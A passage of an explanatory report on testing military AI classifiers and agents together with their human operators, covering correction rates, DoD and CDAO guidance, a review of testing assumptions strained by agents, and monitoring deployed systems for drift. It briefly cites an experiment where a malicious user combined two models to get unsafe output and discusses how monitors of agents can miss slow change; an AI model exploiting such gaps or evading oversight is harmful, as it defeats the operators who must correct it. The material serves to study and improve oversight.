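Each gap is enough to defeat the main claim. For example, if analysts change 4% of the correct labels to incorrect ones, the air force would do better to use the classifier alone, which is wrong on 5% of photographs.

The last row could arise if testers took the known errors from users' reports, which contain only errors that somebody noticed. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the analyst working alone also misclassified 33 of the 50 photographs that the classifier got wrong, and so was right on 34% of them. A test that used reported errors could still give a correction rate of 68%. Testers would discover the conflict when analysts classified ordinary photographs without seeing the labels.

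The US Army left a similar gap when it assumed, without a test, that Patriot operators would compensate for the system's errors.

The official, not the assurance case, decides whether 3% is acceptable, but the case can keep the claim narrow enough to test. Richard and colleagues conclude that documented methods do not support broad claims about how agents behave as whole systems, though they may support claims about a limited role in stated conditions. They compare this with automated driving, where developers declare the conditions a car is designed for and test it in those conditions. Military conditions are harder to declare in advance than weather, road types and speeds, partly because an opponent will try to create conditions that nobody tested.

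### What official guidance asks for

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has published four frameworks for testing AI. They cover models, human systems integration (fitting a system to the people who will use it), systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). *Testing and Evaluation*, a CDAO web page for organisations that want to adopt AI, presents each framework as "what to consider" in a test strategy. A programme that follows them would still have to decide what correction rate is good enough for its mission.

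The same page has six self-assessment questions for organisations, covering relevant measures, component and integration tests, continuous monitoring, signs that a system should be retired, feedback, and the reporting of results. None mentions operators, so an organisation could answer all six well without having tested its system with any users.

Separate frameworks for models and people can also make it impossible to count joint errors. This happens if one team tests the model, another tests the users, and each chooses its own cases. A programme can avoid this with little effort by agreeing on a shared set of cases at the start and keeping every individual answer.

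DoD's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test during development. Testers could count joint errors in any of these areas, but none of the terms requires it. DoD also warns that rapid changes to a system's configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

The guidebook does not focus on systems whose only AI is rules written by programmers, which DoD regards as ordinary software that poses no new test problems. That may be right for the software, but its users can still respond badly. MCAS on the 737 MAX followed simple rules, yet Boeing misjudged how pilots would react when it failed.

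The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers how people and machines work together in more detail. It calls for reliable measures of human performance to compare designs, in addition to questionnaires about users' opinions. It also warns that testers who do not understand how both the human and the system fail may assign them the wrong tasks or overwhelm the human with monitoring. This comes close to asking for error overlap, but separate lists of failures would not show how often both fail on the same case. The guidebook's list of teaming challenges does not include that rate.

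The Department of Defense acknowledges that current measures rely on test cases that do not account for people and machines working as partners, and that reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters in a complex setting. This is a fair concern for a pilot who directs several drones, but programmes with simpler systems need not wait for new measures, because they can calculate an analyst's correction and wrongful override rates from accuracy alone.

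The guidebook is not a directive, and it covers only military systems that act physically and independently. It excludes decision aids, so a programme buying a classifier to advise analysts would have to rely on teaming advice written for other kinds of machines.

In Britain, the evidence required from testing depends on whether operators count as part of the system. Richard and colleagues use the UK Ministry of Defence's (2026) definition of test and evaluation as collecting and analysing evidence about how systems behave and perform, to understand them, improve them and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. If the system includes its operators, as Boardman argued in Seoul, their correction rate is part of that evidence. Otherwise, a test team could satisfy the definition with results for the software alone.

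These questions became more pressing in June 2026, when the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, launched Agent Network. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

### Agents and the eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues wrote their August 2026 review to find out how much confidence such promises deserve. They took the 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. An agent that keeps a memory, chooses its own tools and delegates work to other agents strains all eight assumptions they found.

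| Assumption behind established tests | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example of each | Actions that look alike may have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and services is fixed | New tools and agents can join after the test |
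| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | An early variation carries over into every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents act on each other's output, which nobody can specify beforehand |
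| A human operator can keep the system under control | The operator's understanding goes out of date, and there is less time to step in |

One of their invented scenarios illustrates the first row. An agent that allocates forces proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other protects the main attack force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before the attack. A tester who classes both moves as "unit reassignments" and tries one example could easily pick the harmless one.

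For evidence on combined parts, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which a malicious user got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by using them together. The experiment did not involve cooperating military agents, so the figures may not carry over to them. But it shows that testing models separately for safety can miss what they make possible together, much as testing a person and a machine separately can.

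The review has limits. Its sources are public, so it could miss classified tests or informal practice that already deals with some of these problems. Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, not from tests on a working system. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they chose through personal contacts.

#### The assumption that the review leaves unassessed

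Richard and colleagues propose ten claims that could support an assurance case for agents. The claims cover the first seven assumptions but not human supervision. They give two reasons for leaving it out. First, supervision depends on both the operator and the system, and the methods for studying operators lie outside the documents they reviewed. This is a little surprising, since human-machine teaming was one of the eight headings under which they collected practices. Second, nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system appropriately without first measuring how it behaves.

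The second reason is sound for an agent that changes every week. But testers can freeze a version of the agent, insert errors into its plans and measure how many the operators correct. The result would apply only to that version, yet it would be better than no evidence, and a low correction rate would be a reason to delay fielding.

According to the review, such a test should examine whether operators have an accurate picture of what the agent is doing, the authority to stop it and enough time to act. Studies of remote supervision consistently found that available time was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and it often mattered more than experience.

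Officers run short of time to check proposals when the agent sets the pace. Suppose an agent proposes 40 reallocations an hour and an officer needs three minutes to check each one properly. The officer can check 20 of them and has to approve the rest unread. If the officer corrects 70% of the errors in the proposals they check, the overall correction rate is 35%. A test at 20 proposals an hour would have shown a rate of 70%, so testers need to run the agent at the fastest rate it will reach in service.

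### When old evidence lapses

A test result applies to a particular machine, its users and their setting, so a change in any of them can make the result out of date. A programme might decide in advance which claims about the classifier and its analysts would need new evidence after such a change.

| Change | Claims that need new evidence |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | All four, even if the overall error rate stays the same |
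| New screen design | Correction rate and wrongful overrides |
| New users or different training | Correction rate, wrongful overrides and joint errors |
| Longer shifts or a heavier workload | Correction rate, wrongful overrides and joint errors |
| New region, season or mission | All four |
| New tools or memories, if the system is an agent | All four, possibly without any declared change |

A new model may fail on different photographs, and existing users bring habits from the old one. Changes of mission are easier to overlook because the equipment stays the same. The Department of Defense notes that the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for fixed targets such as buildings, but its users found ways to hit moving vehicles with it. Seemingly small changes can matter too. In Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield simulation, enlarging the map changed how well some ways of dividing the work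 performed compared with others, so a new setting may call for a new division of work as well as a new test.

Few programmes would have the resources to repeat every human test after every software update. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, which authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. For a combined system, the plan should limit both the overall error rate and the number of cases that the new version gets wrong but the old one got right. If an update exceeds the second limit, the plan should require a short test with existing users.

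Agents need a different trigger because they can change without an update. One proposal in the review is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, regularly give it a sample of real inputs, and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service. A growing difference would prompt a new assessment. This comparison detects changes only in the agent. To detect changes in the analysts, a programme can repeat its original test every few months with new photographs of similar difficulty.

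In both cases, the comparison should be with the results the official based the decision on. Richard and colleagues warn that a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline. For example, an analyst who corrects slightly fewer errors each month will always look much the same as the month before.

### What a log records

Helmer and colleagues argue that methods for testing systems with people need to be adapted for deployed AI, which requires monitoring throughout its life. The system's own log is the easiest source of data. For each photograph, it can record the classifier's version, label and confidence, the analyst's final label, how long the analyst took, and conditions such as fog. If analysts answer before they see the classifier's label, the log should include that first answer too.

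Richard and colleagues also want operators' rejections recorded, along with the reasons for them. They point out that approvals can become more common because a system has improved or because approval has become routine. The invented figures below show how hard it is to tell these two causes apart, assuming that analysts who change a wrong label always change it to the right one.

| | At first | Better classifier | Less careful analysts |
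|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Correction rate | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Wrongful override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Approved labels | 96.1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Final error | 2.95% | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The approval rate rises by the same amount in both cases, but the final error falls in one and increases by more than half in the other. Analysts who have stopped checking will probably approve labels faster, so response times are a clue, although people also work faster with practice.

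Logged corrections can also be misleading. At the initial rates, analysts who check 10,000 labels change 395 of them. They correct 300 wrong labels and make 95 correct ones wrong, but all 395 log entries look like corrections. A supervisor who counted every entry as a machine error would think the classifier had made 395 errors and the analysts had caught them all.

The classifier made 500 errors, and the analysts approved 200 of them. These joint errors look the same in the log as the 9,405 correct labels that the analysts approved. A patrol may later discover some of them, for example by finding a bus where the report listed a truck, but patrols visit few of the places in the photographs.

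#### Checking some of the agreements

Logs that keep the analyst's first answer make a shortcut tempting. A reviewer could settle every disagreement and use the results to estimate the joint errors, assuming that the two sides fail independently:

estimated joint errors = (only the person right × only the machine right) / both right

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, this gives 17 × 67 / 883, or about 1, but the true number was 33. The shortcut fails because it assumes away the overlap it is supposed to measure.

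To count joint errors, a reviewer has to check a random sample of the cases where the log shows no disagreement. In a sample of 500 approved labels, the reviewer can expect to find about 10 errors. The reviewer should not see the classifier's label or the analyst's decision. Where possible, they should also have better evidence, such as a second photograph from another angle, because a reviewer working from the same blurred picture may make the same mistake.

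Sampling more heavily in fog or on long shifts will find more errors for the same effort, but the programme should adjust for this when it estimates the overall error rate. It should also check a sample of the changed labels to separate corrections from wrongful overrides.

Someone also has to decide beforehand what result will prompt action. Richard and colleagues call this threshold a primary unresolved problem. They recommend defining the conditions under which evidence expires and naming a party responsible for the remaining uncertainty. CDAO similarly asks organisations whether they have clear indicators for retiring a system.

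A programme can at least calculate how often a threshold would trigger an investigation. Suppose it checks 500 approved labels each month and investigates if it finds 17 or more errors. At the original rates, chance alone would trigger an investigation in fewer than one month in 20. If the correction rate fell to 25%, the sample would contain about 19 errors on average, and the programme would investigate in about seven months out of ten. With 100 checks a month, it would expect about two errors at the original rates and four after the decline, and could easily mistake one situation for the other.
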